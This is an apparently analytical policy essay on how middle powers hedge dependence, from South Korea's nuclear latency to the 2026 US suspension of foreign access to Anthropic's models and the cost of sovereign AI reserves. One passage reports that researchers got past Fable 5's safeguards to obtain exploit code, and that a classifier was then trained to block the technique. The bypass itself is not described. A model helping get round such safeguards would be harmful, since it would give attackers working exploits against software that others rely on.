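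Park most likely began a covert effort to get a weapons option and tried to bargain with it after he was caught. The effort never became a hedge in Levite's sense, because South Korea could not have built a weapon within a few years using its own technology. How far Park meant to go is uncertain, since his papers may not have survived and the American intelligence assessment of January 1975 was still classified when Burr wrote.

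### The experiments disclosed in 2004

In 1991 the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea. The two Koreas then agreed in a joint declaration, which took effect in 1992, not to have nuclear weapons or any enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea later broke this agreement.

In 2004, after bringing the Additional Protocol into force, South Korea told the IAEA about experiments it should have reported years earlier. Scientists at a state research institute had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982 and enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. The government said it had not known about or authorised the work.

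The amounts were thousands of times too small for a weapon, and the IAEA found no sign that the experiments had continued. Its board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. The episode suggests that a government can give up a weapons programme while its scientists keep some of the skills and curiosity that went with it. It also gave sceptics in Washington a reason to be cautious when South Korea later asked for more freedom to handle nuclear fuel.

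### Public support and the Washington Declaration

Most South Koreans now tell pollsters that they want their country to have nuclear weapons. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found 71% in favour in a poll published in 2022. But in a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, a state think tank, support fell from about 60% to under 40% when the questions included consequences such as sanctions or the loss of the American alliance. Washington had warned Park of much the same consequences.

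In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration, which created a Nuclear Consultative Group where the two governments discuss nuclear planning. The United States promised to make every effort to consult South Korea before using nuclear weapons on the peninsula, and agreed to send a nuclear-armed submarine on a visit. Yoon in turn reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States.

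The declaration seems to have rewarded South Korea's restraint with consultation instead of hardware. The United States conceded little, since its president kept sole authority over the weapons and none returned to South Korean soil. Volpe's theory would predict little more, because South Korea had no fuel plant to make its threat credible.

### The 2025 understanding and the stalled talks

Under its current agreement with the United States, South Korea needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, asked for more freedom to do both and for help with nuclear-powered submarines. The submarines would carry conventional weapons but need reactor fuel, which South Korea cannot make.

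Lee and President Trump reached an understanding at a summit in October 2025 and published it as a joint fact sheet in November. *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reports that the understanding combined $350 billion of South Korean investment with tariff concessions, American backing for the submarines and a path towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing. None of these commitments legally depends on the others.

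A year later, South Korea has neither the fuel nor the new rights. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park Ji-won, 2026) reported that formal talks opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026. Ji writes that the talks have effectively stalled since that first meeting, and South Korea's National Security Office has acknowledged that delays in the investment projects held them up. Sabah's *Güney Kore ve ABD'den kritik görüşme* (2026) reports that Lee raised the submarines, enrichment and reprocessing with Trump again in September, in a half-hour meeting at the United Nations.

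On 6 November South Korea's defence procurement agency approved a plan to start the submarine project in 2027 and deploy the first boat in the late 2030s. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that Seoul wants a separate fuel agreement under the part of American law that covers military nuclear cooperation. It cites the American and British plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines as a precedent. This route would avoid reopening the civilian agreement, but Congress would still scrutinise the deal.

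The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that month's elections. A former South Korean vice defence minister told Bahk that the party's many non-proliferation advocates could add constraints, though the party has not publicly opposed the submarines. One likely concern is that safeguards rules let a state withdraw nuclear material from routine inspection while a submarine is using it. *여야, 핵잠 열쇠 쥔 美민주당 설득 나선다* (송, 2026) reports that politicians from both main South Korean parties plan to lobby the Democrats, and that the fuel talks have made no progress.

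### Whether talk of a bomb won these concessions

Fuhrmann thinks that when American allies talk about getting the bomb, they usually want Washington to strengthen its commitment to them. Spain tried this in 1973 by showing Kissinger a study of its ability to build a weapon quickly. The timing of the Washington Declaration fits this pattern. Yoon raised the possibility of a bomb in January, and in the April declaration the United States offered consultation and Yoon promised restraint. But North Korean missiles could by then reach American cities, which gave South Koreans reason to doubt that the United States would risk a nuclear war for them. Biden might therefore have offered reassurance even if Yoon had said nothing.

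The link is weaker for the 2025 understanding. Lee's government presented enrichment as a matter of fuel supply and distanced itself from calls for a bomb. Such calls may even have done harm. In January 2025 the US Energy Department put South Korea on a list of sensitive countries, which subjects visiting researchers to extra checks. Seoul blamed security lapses at an American laboratory, while many South Korean commentators blamed the talk of nuclear weapons. Eliot Kang, a former American non-proliferation official, warned in June 2026 that such talk could complicate the submarine negotiations, according to *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026).

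South Korea also had plenty to offer that was unrelated to a bomb. Of the $350 billion, $150 billion is for shipbuilding and the rest for energy and advanced technology, according to an article by its ambassador in Washington, summarised in *강경화 "핵잠·원자력 협력 진전되면 한미동맹 강화"* (정, 2026). The two governments have also agreed on a framework for South Korean companies to invest up to $120 billion in eight large American reactors. In October, an American official called South Korean firms' participation in the expansion of nuclear power "almost mandatory", according to *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (Park Ji-won, 2026).

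The United States probably made its promises in the 2025 deal, which it has yet to carry out, more for South Korea's money and industrial capacity than out of fear of a South Korean bomb. The best evidence is the delays since June. The security talks stopped when the investment fell behind, even though public support for a bomb had not gone away and North Korea was as dangerous as before. If fear of a bomb had been the main reason for the American offer, late investment projects should not have mattered so much. Talk of a bomb probably did help South Korea get the consultation it won in 2023.

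## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to American AI models

On 12 June 2026, the United States cut the rest of the world off from two American AI models in one evening by sending a letter to the company that made them. The suspension applied to allies and rivals alike. It lasted less than three weeks, but it showed how quickly an AI middle power could lose access to a frontier model. By comparison, the United States needed nearly two years, and French cooperation, to make South Korea give up its nuclear reprocessing plant.

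### From wider access to none

The company was Anthropic, based in San Francisco. In early April it had started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic would not release it to the public. The partners used it to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers did. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a report that the countries included Japan, South Korea, Sweden, France and Germany.

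A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. Researchers at Amazon then got past those safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

After the US government learned of this, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying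 Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, did find them in later tests.

On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get the new GPT-5.6 models at first. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, put the number at 20. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to submit their most powerful models for government review before release. The review was voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because its main rival had just lost its best product.

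| Model | Who went without it | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All users | 12 June | 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | The few Glasswing partners that had it | 12 June | 26 June for approved US organisations, later for others |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except the approved partners | 26 June | 9 July |

Washington's order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Anthropic's new partners in allied countries therefore probably kept Mythos Preview and had to wait for its successor. Accounts that say Washington took away the access they had just received are probably wrong.

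The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its new models and safeguards, and computing power to test them. OpenAI got clearance to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

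### The legal authority

American export rules allow the Commerce Department to require a single company, with immediate effect, to get a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

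The second ground is hard to reconcile with a ban that also covered Canadians and Japanese. Using a model over the internet also may not count as an export, since the user receives answers but never the model itself. The Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

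The government's best reply may be that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes work out the code from the program. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, was more sympathetic and thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework.

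A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order. For foreign users, the order's speed mattered more than its legal weaknesses, because the letter took effect at once and a lawsuit takes months. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

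### How allied governments answered

The European Commission responded on 14 June that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. The next day its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She also cited the episode as a reason to depend less on foreign technology. *Dependence Day?* (2026), from the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, described the order as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

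G7 leaders were meeting that week in Evian, France. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" with the United States. President Macron led talks with them and with the heads of AI companies about supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners", as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported. More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

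None of these responses included a threat to withhold something the United States needed, such as chip-making equipment. The responses may have added to the pressure on Washington, but there is little sign that they decided the outcome. Anthropic's account of the negotiations describes its work with the US government, Amazon and other companies, but mentions no role for allied governments. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else.

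Macron's proposal also accepted much of the American position. Under a trusted-partner scheme, some European organisations would keep access in a crisis, but the United States could still decide which ones.

### Limiting access without cutting it off

A complete cut-off is a crude measure, and suppliers can limit foreigners' access in several other ways. There were examples of each in 2026, although most also applied to Americans.

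One way to limit access to AI models is to sort users into tiers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few vetted organisations and Fable 5 to the public. When the government first eased its order on 26 June, it created another tier by exempting approved organisations. Foreign employees of those organisations could use Mythos 5 again, but a foreign company doing the same work could not.

Another option is to delay. The executive order allows for up to 30 days of government review before a release, which gives American agencies a head start even if every foreign customer later gets the same model. Companies can gain one too. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that by late May a handful of American firms had been using Mythos for two months. When Anthropic told the government it wanted to expand access, Washington intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power.

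A supplier can also provide a weaker version. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. A supplier can also ration use. For the first week after Fable 5 came back, many subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to pay for it with credits. This limit applied in every country, but a government or company could set a lower one for foreigners.

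These measures are easier to sustain than a cut-off because they cause less disruption and are harder to notice. A hospital will complain at once if its model disappears overnight, but it may never know what it has missed if each new model arrives three months late. A promise of "access" is therefore worth little to a middle power unless it specifies which version, how soon and how much.

Access to the most capable models can also be granted as a favour. In early June, after talks between Anthropic and the Commission, the EU's cybersecurity agency was about to become the first EU body with access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). OpenAI had also decided to give the Commission access to OpenAI's cybersecurity model. The countries in the June expansion of Glasswing were all on good terms with the United States. But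 those given access as a favour have no right to keep it. On 3 June, nine days before the order, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that siding with a superpower would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a country loses when its access is suspended depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. The premium varies by task. An office that uses AI to draft letters might lose almost nothing by switching to an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run, but a bank trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do could lose a great deal.

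*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, derives four scenarios from the frontier premium and the speed of progress. The article places Chokepoint World where progress is fast and the premium is large. The names of the other three scenarios suggest which combination each represents, and the two variables suggest a policy for each.

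| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold something the United States needs, to secure access |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate for a good tier and use the time to build alternatives |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopt AI quickly and reform institutions to cope with it |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Buy cheap models and concentrate on using them well |

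In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Huge amounts of compute bring large gains, developers learn to prevent distillation, and export controls preserve the American lead in chips. The United States then has the means and the motive to keep the best models to itself. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise some middle powers to find a position in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. They consider this useful in almost every scenario, so it is a reasonable choice for a government that cannot predict which one will occur.

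The evidence from 2026 points to fast progress. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to the public, and a week later it released Fable 5. By the end of that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, using about a third as much output. Progress did not slow in the second half of the year.

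The evidence on the premium is more mixed. Kimi K2.7 found the flaws that had prompted the order, so the premium for that task was close to zero. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. It has often warned that Chinese developers use distillation to copy its models, so a central condition of Chokepoint World did not hold. But Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's progress barely reduces the premium for a middle power, because OpenAI is subject to the same government. Fast progress also makes a delay more harmful, since a model that is six months behind has missed more.

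Late 2026 therefore looks most like Chokepoint World for cybersecurity and other sensitive work, and more like Transform or Die for everyday uses. A middle power's ministries and firms could probably manage with older or open models for most of their work. Its cyber defenders would be much worse off, particularly if attackers had the newer models.

### Whether lost revenue would prevent a lasting cut-off

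American AI companies want foreign customers, and some analysts think this protects middle powers. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the more these countries use frontier AI, the more it costs companies to cut them off. It also recommends that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access and invest in the companies.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in serving its customers and thought the June order was a mistake, but it complied the same day. The need for revenue can deter a company from cutting off foreign users, but here the government made the decision. Commercial interest can protect those users only if the company can persuade the government to take it into account.

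The short duration fits the revenue argument better. Both companies pressed for wider access, and OpenAI said publicly that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so it never threatened most foreign business. But the government's complaint about Fable 5 was specific, and Anthropic could fix the problem in two weeks with a new classifier. Nobody knows how long the suspension would have lasted if the danger had come from the model's basic abilities and had no quick fix.

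Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans, so the order also took Fable 5 away from American companies, which gave Washington a domestic reason to settle. This accidental protection for foreigners may not last. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises businesses to identify which of their users are foreign nationals, in case other models face similar controls. Once developers can check nationality reliably, the government could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing American voters or firms, and would be under less pressure to relent.

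Bad relations between the Trump administration and Anthropic may also have contributed to the suspension. Earlier in the year, the government had tried to label the company a supply-chain risk. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce. The quarrel cannot be the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. To the extent that the order did come from a personal quarrel, it is a poor guide to future policy.

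A long and complete cut-off is probably unlikely, because American companies would lose a large part of their market. Foreign revenue offers much less protection against a short suspension of the newest models, or against a policy of supplying them to foreigners late and in weaker versions. Under such a policy, the companies could keep most of their foreign income.

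## Compute and talent held in reserve to build a substitute model

Foreign revenue gives middle powers only partial protection, so some analysts want governments to prepare a substitute. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) made this case in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, a month before the American suspension. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete with the leading developers, and cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take a decade. But they also argue that Europe would have no fallback in a crisis if it simply adopted foreign AI. As a middle course, they propose AI latency, in which Europe would use foreign models in normal times but stay ready to replace them.

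### The five elements of the proposal

Ward-Jackson and McBride propose that a coalition of willing countries start without waiting for all of Europe to agree. Each country would have a national centre of open-source expertise, such as Mistral in France or an expanded AI Security Institute in Britain.

The coalition would set up a permanent team to adapt leading open-weight models through further training or distillation. It would pay for good datasets and for shared computing centres on European soil, large enough for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. It would keep people in Europe who know every step of the work, from preparing data to testing safety. Governments would buy some open-source AI and practise switching suppliers, so that a ministry could replace its model during a crisis. They would agree in advance which event would trigger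 a rapid expansion.

A downloaded open-weight model and software that can switch to it are useful within hours of a cut-off, while compute and researchers for a new model are useful only if the cut-off lasts for months. The June suspension ended in less than three weeks, too soon for anyone to have trained a replacement, so only the cheaper elements, the downloaded model and the switching software, would have helped.

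The trigger is the least developed part. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, the promise of mutual defence, and suggest sudden export restrictions, regulatory divergence or disrupted access in critical sectors as thresholds. An export ban would be obvious, but regulatory divergence builds up over years, and governments could disagree about whether it had gone far enough. The list also omits the likelier problem of a supplier giving foreigners its models late or in weaker versions. A measured gap might work better, such as the best model on sale in Europe trailing the best one on sale in America by a set margin for three months.

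Ward-Jackson and McBride call Japan the clearest example of nuclear latency, but they overstate how ready it is to build a weapon and how deliberately it reached that position. Most of its plutonium is abroad, and its fuel programme began as energy policy. Europeans should worry most about the veto players that Hymans describes, because a coalition of governments would have even more of them than Japan does.

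Japan's experience does support another part of the proposal, because it shows that a programme with civilian uses can last for decades. Ward-Jackson and McBride expect their engineers to adapt models for European firms in peacetime.

### A breakout time for AI

The nearest AI equivalent of a nuclear breakout time is how long a reserve of chips would need to train one large model.

Suppose Europe holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. That is roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common unit for comparing AI compute. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume they achieve 40% of their peak. There are 86,400 seconds in a day:

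100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use for a frontier developer, would take about 29 days.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020. At that rate, the time a compute reserve of fixed size needs to match a frontier training run also grows fivefold each year.

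| Year | Frontier training run (operations) | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 29 days | 100,000 |
| One year later | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 145 days | 500,000 |
| Two years later | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | About two years | 2.5 million |

The frontier has already passed the starting point. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, for the July 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers disclose little about newer models, but if the trend has continued, the largest runs now use about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the reserve would need almost four years to match one.

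No developer would start a training run that long. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months. Even a reserve that could at first train a substitute model in 29 days would exceed that limit after about 17 months.

Europe would have to increase its compute reserve fivefold every year to stay at 29 days. Because chips improve, each dollar buys about 49% more computing power each year, so spending would have to grow only about 3.4-fold. A government that spent $1 billion in the first year would need $3.4 billion in the second and more than $11 billion in the third.

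A country can build a good-enough model without matching the largest training runs. Training methods improve, so the same chips can produce a better model each year. A fixed reserve can therefore meet a fixed need, such as translating documents or summarising medical records, with less of its compute each year. But the leading developers have those methods too, as well as more chips, so the gap still widens, and a fixed reserve cannot keep a country's cyber defenders level with attackers who use the newest models.

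### What the 29 days leave out

Like the nuclear estimates that Levite and Dalton criticise, this sum leaves out most of what the finished product needs. It covers only the final training run. Developers try out many smaller models first, and Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on research and experiments of this kind. A team that skipped these experiments would risk wasting its month on a bad design.

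A substitute model would also need compute to serve its users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and serving about a billion users, so it used about one H100-equivalent to serve every 1,150 users. At that ratio, 100,000 chips could serve about 115 million of the European Union's roughly 450 million inhabitants, but only if none of the chips were used for training. This crude ratio probably overstates how many people the reserve could serve, because AI agents that work for hours need far more compute than a chatbot that answers questions.

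The reserve would also need data already collected, cleaned and licensed, and a team that has recently trained a large model. It would need spare chips because hardware fails and the foreign supplier may refuse to replace it.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea has gone further than most middle powers in testing whether a country can build its own model. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government launched a contest in June 2025 to build a model with at least 95% of the performance of the leading models. It chose five teams and planned to eliminate the weakest about every six months.

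*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed account of Korea's program. The government budgeted about $350 million in total. For the first round, it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s and spent about $45 million on data that all the teams could share, mostly Korean books, news and broadcasts.

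In January 2026 the government removed two teams. One had finished last. The other, led by the internet company Naver, had used components from Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound. Naver said it could replace them at any time, but the government required contestants to train every part themselves. It filled the vacant place with Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees.

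Motif then built the best model in the contest. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that this was the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China. Kan and colleagues put the compute cost, including experiments, at only about $15 million. Motif had 768 Nvidia B200 chips. If those chips had spent six months on a single run at 40% of their peak speed, they would have performed roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The 100,000-chip reserve could perform that many in about three days.

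A useful model is therefore well within a middle power's reach. Motif's release dates are a better guide to breakout time than the calculation. The company released its first small model in June 2025 and Motif 3 in July 2026, so an expert team with modest hardware took about thirteen months to get from one to the other.

Matching the frontier proved much harder. According to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), Motif scored 47 points, the leading American models scored 61 to 63, and the 95% target required more than 57. Kan and colleagues note that a gap of ten points or more on this index has almost always meant a step change in ability.

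The government nonetheless eliminated Motif in August. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and expert and user reviews made up the rest. Kim (2026) reports final totals of 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif. Officials said Motif's model was less usable. Kan and colleagues call the decision baffling and point out that users knew whose model they were testing. Some people had suspected contestants of tuning their models to the tests, but 안 (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

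The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 B200s for the second half of 2026, at a rental cost of about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. The government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that South Korea also plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, ten times the budget of the contest, in what may become a single company. About 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won would buy data. Private partners would have to match the state's money. President Lee Jae Myung has also proposed spending 21.3 trillion won on AI, chips and data centres in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*.

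If each new chip did the work of five H100s, the purchase would amount to 50,000 H100s and could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> run in about 58 days. That is a large reserve, but the smallest of the five leading American developers that Epoch AI studied already had about twelve times as much a year ago. Officials have stated a correspondingly modest aim, which is for the new model to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models.

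South Korea may soon have far more compute than this on its territory. In July its companies announced $919 billion of data centres, expected to draw 8.4 gigawatts by 2029, more than four times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Kan and colleagues expect much of this capacity to serve Anthropic or OpenAI, but think it gives South Korea the option to scale up its own work. In a crisis the government might try to take over some of it, but would then be breaking contracts with the companies whose models it wanted back.

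### Singapore and Switzerland

Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to copy Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which adapts other developers' open-weight models to the languages of Southeast Asia. A national programme that began in 2023 with S$70 million (about US$51 million) funds SEA-LION and, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, is also meant to develop Singapore's AI talent.

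The adaptation is cheap. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes further pretraining of two of Nvidia's open Nemotron models on 32 H200 chips, for 114 hours in one case and 187 in the other. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the two runs would cost about $29,000. After these runs and the later stages of training, the larger model's score on a test of Southeast Asian languages rose from 49.3 to 63.4, and the smaller one's from 46.1 to 51.6.

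Adapting an existing model takes little compute because another developer has already done almost all the training. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that when Singapore's SEA-LION moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's in 2025, it added 100 billion tokens (chunks of text) to a model that Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion. The addition was less than 0.3% of the total.

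SEA-LION is good evidence that Singapore can adapt models and switch suppliers, since it has used models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia. It provides little evidence on whether Singapore could pretrain a large model on its own. When a member of parliament asked how the government measured the programme's success, the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) cited skills engineers had gained and organisations that used the models, including Singapore's central bank, but gave no performance figures.

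Switzerland has tried the harder task, training a model from scratch, on a small scale. In September 2025 its two federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre released the result, an open model called Apertus. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the 100,000-chip reserve could perform in less than two days. Apertus was well behind the leading models when it came out, but Switzerland now has people who have taken a public model through every stage, and Singapore's method cannot provide that experience.

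### Why talent is the hardest part to store

A government can stockpile chips but not people who know how to train large models, because people can leave and their knowledge goes out of date. Much of that knowledge, such as which experiments to skip, how to rescue an unstable run and which data cause subtle harm, never appears in papers. Researchers learn it by training large models, and most of the largest runs take place inside a few American and Chinese companies.

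The think tank MacroPolo found that 42% of leading researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a major AI conference, worked in the United States and 28% in China. The remaining 30% worked in all other countries combined. The count probably understates the American lead in building frontier models, since American companies now publish little of their best work.

A country also cannot always count on the AI researchers who live there. Britain has many people who can build a frontier model because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but they work for an American company and would count towards a British reserve only if they changed employer in a crisis.

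Money alone does not attract this talent. South Korea offered each team in its contest about $1.4 million to recruit from overseas, and Kan and colleagues report that only Upstage accepted. The sum was small for an industry in which companies compete fiercely for a few hundred people.

A model-building team can be small. Motif has fewer than 30 staff, and the page for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* lists 41 team members. A middle power can afford to pay a group of that size well, but losing five people from so small a group could end a national capability.

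Regular work is probably the best way to keep skilled staff. A team that trains a new model every year stays in practice and has a reason to remain, unlike one that waits for an emergency. South Korea's contest handled this badly. It gave several teams experience, then cut off support for Motif, the one with the best technical results. The ministry told reporters that Motif could apply to other programmes but would get no special help. Kan and colleagues fear that the company may have to leave the country to find money and chips. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, has admitted that the format stigmatised the losers.

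### Leicht's case against inferior models

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht doubts that a weaker substitute model would suffice. Leicht expects AI to make competition so tight that small differences in model ability decide who wins. Firms with weaker models would lose business to foreign rivals. Officials would struggle with a flood of AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings. Hackers would use stolen or near-frontier models, and a country with worse models would be at a disadvantage against them.

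Leicht also thinks that national champions are dangerous because they fail slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million into a domestic developer will want to hear that things are going well, and will put off negotiating for foreign models. It may then force its hospitals and ministries to use the inferior domestic model. Leicht would rather governments signed long-term agreements with several foreign developers.

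The argument about margins is strongest for security, where an attacker can choose the best available tool, and weaker elsewhere. Leicht's examples are high-frequency trading and the competition among AI developers, two of the few businesses in which a tiny lead is very valuable. A tax office that reorganises its work around last year's model may well gain more than one that buys this year's model without changing how it works.

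South Korea's experience partly supports Leicht. The government acknowledged after little more than a year that rapid progress abroad had changed the competition, so this failure was not especially slow. But the government responded with a project ten times as large. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes an academic who pointed out that if the new project succeeds, companies and public bodies will have little reason to use the contest's models.

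Leicht and the advocates of AI latency disagree less than it first appears. Leicht accepts that a complete cut-off is possible and suggests that European allies might keep a developer like Mistral as a joint fallback. Ward-Jackson and McBride do not want Europe to try to catch up with the frontier. They disagree with Leicht about procurement. They want governments to commit to buying some open-source AI, while Leicht sees such commitments as a first step towards protecting bad products.

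A reasonable compromise would be to use the substitute regularly, in drills and for work where it performs as well as the foreign model, and to let users choose the better model for everything else. In an emergency, the alternative to the substitute is having no model at all. This insurance is easy to justify at Motif's price, even if the model competes poorly in normal times, but a government needs a better reason to spend 4.7 trillion won.

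### Chinese models and American chips

A reserve built on open-weight models usually depends on Chinese work. Kan and colleagues describe Motif 3 as the best open-source model from outside China, which implies that the best overall were Chinese. A European team that wanted the strongest starting point would probably choose a Chinese model.

This dependence is milder than reliance on a model that runs in a foreign data centre. Once a government has downloaded the weights, it can run them without sending any data abroad, and nobody can switch them off. But Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models once foreigners rely on them, as Leicht warns. The security questions about using Chinese models also remain unresolved. Licences are tightening too. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, requires any business that earns more than $20 million a year from serving models to negotiate a separate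 agreement.

One alternative is Beam, an open-weight model that the American start-up Reflection released in October. The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings* (2026) reports that Beam compares well on reasoning tests with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Singapore's latest switch, from Alibaba's models to Nvidia's, shows that a small team can change the model it builds on within months.

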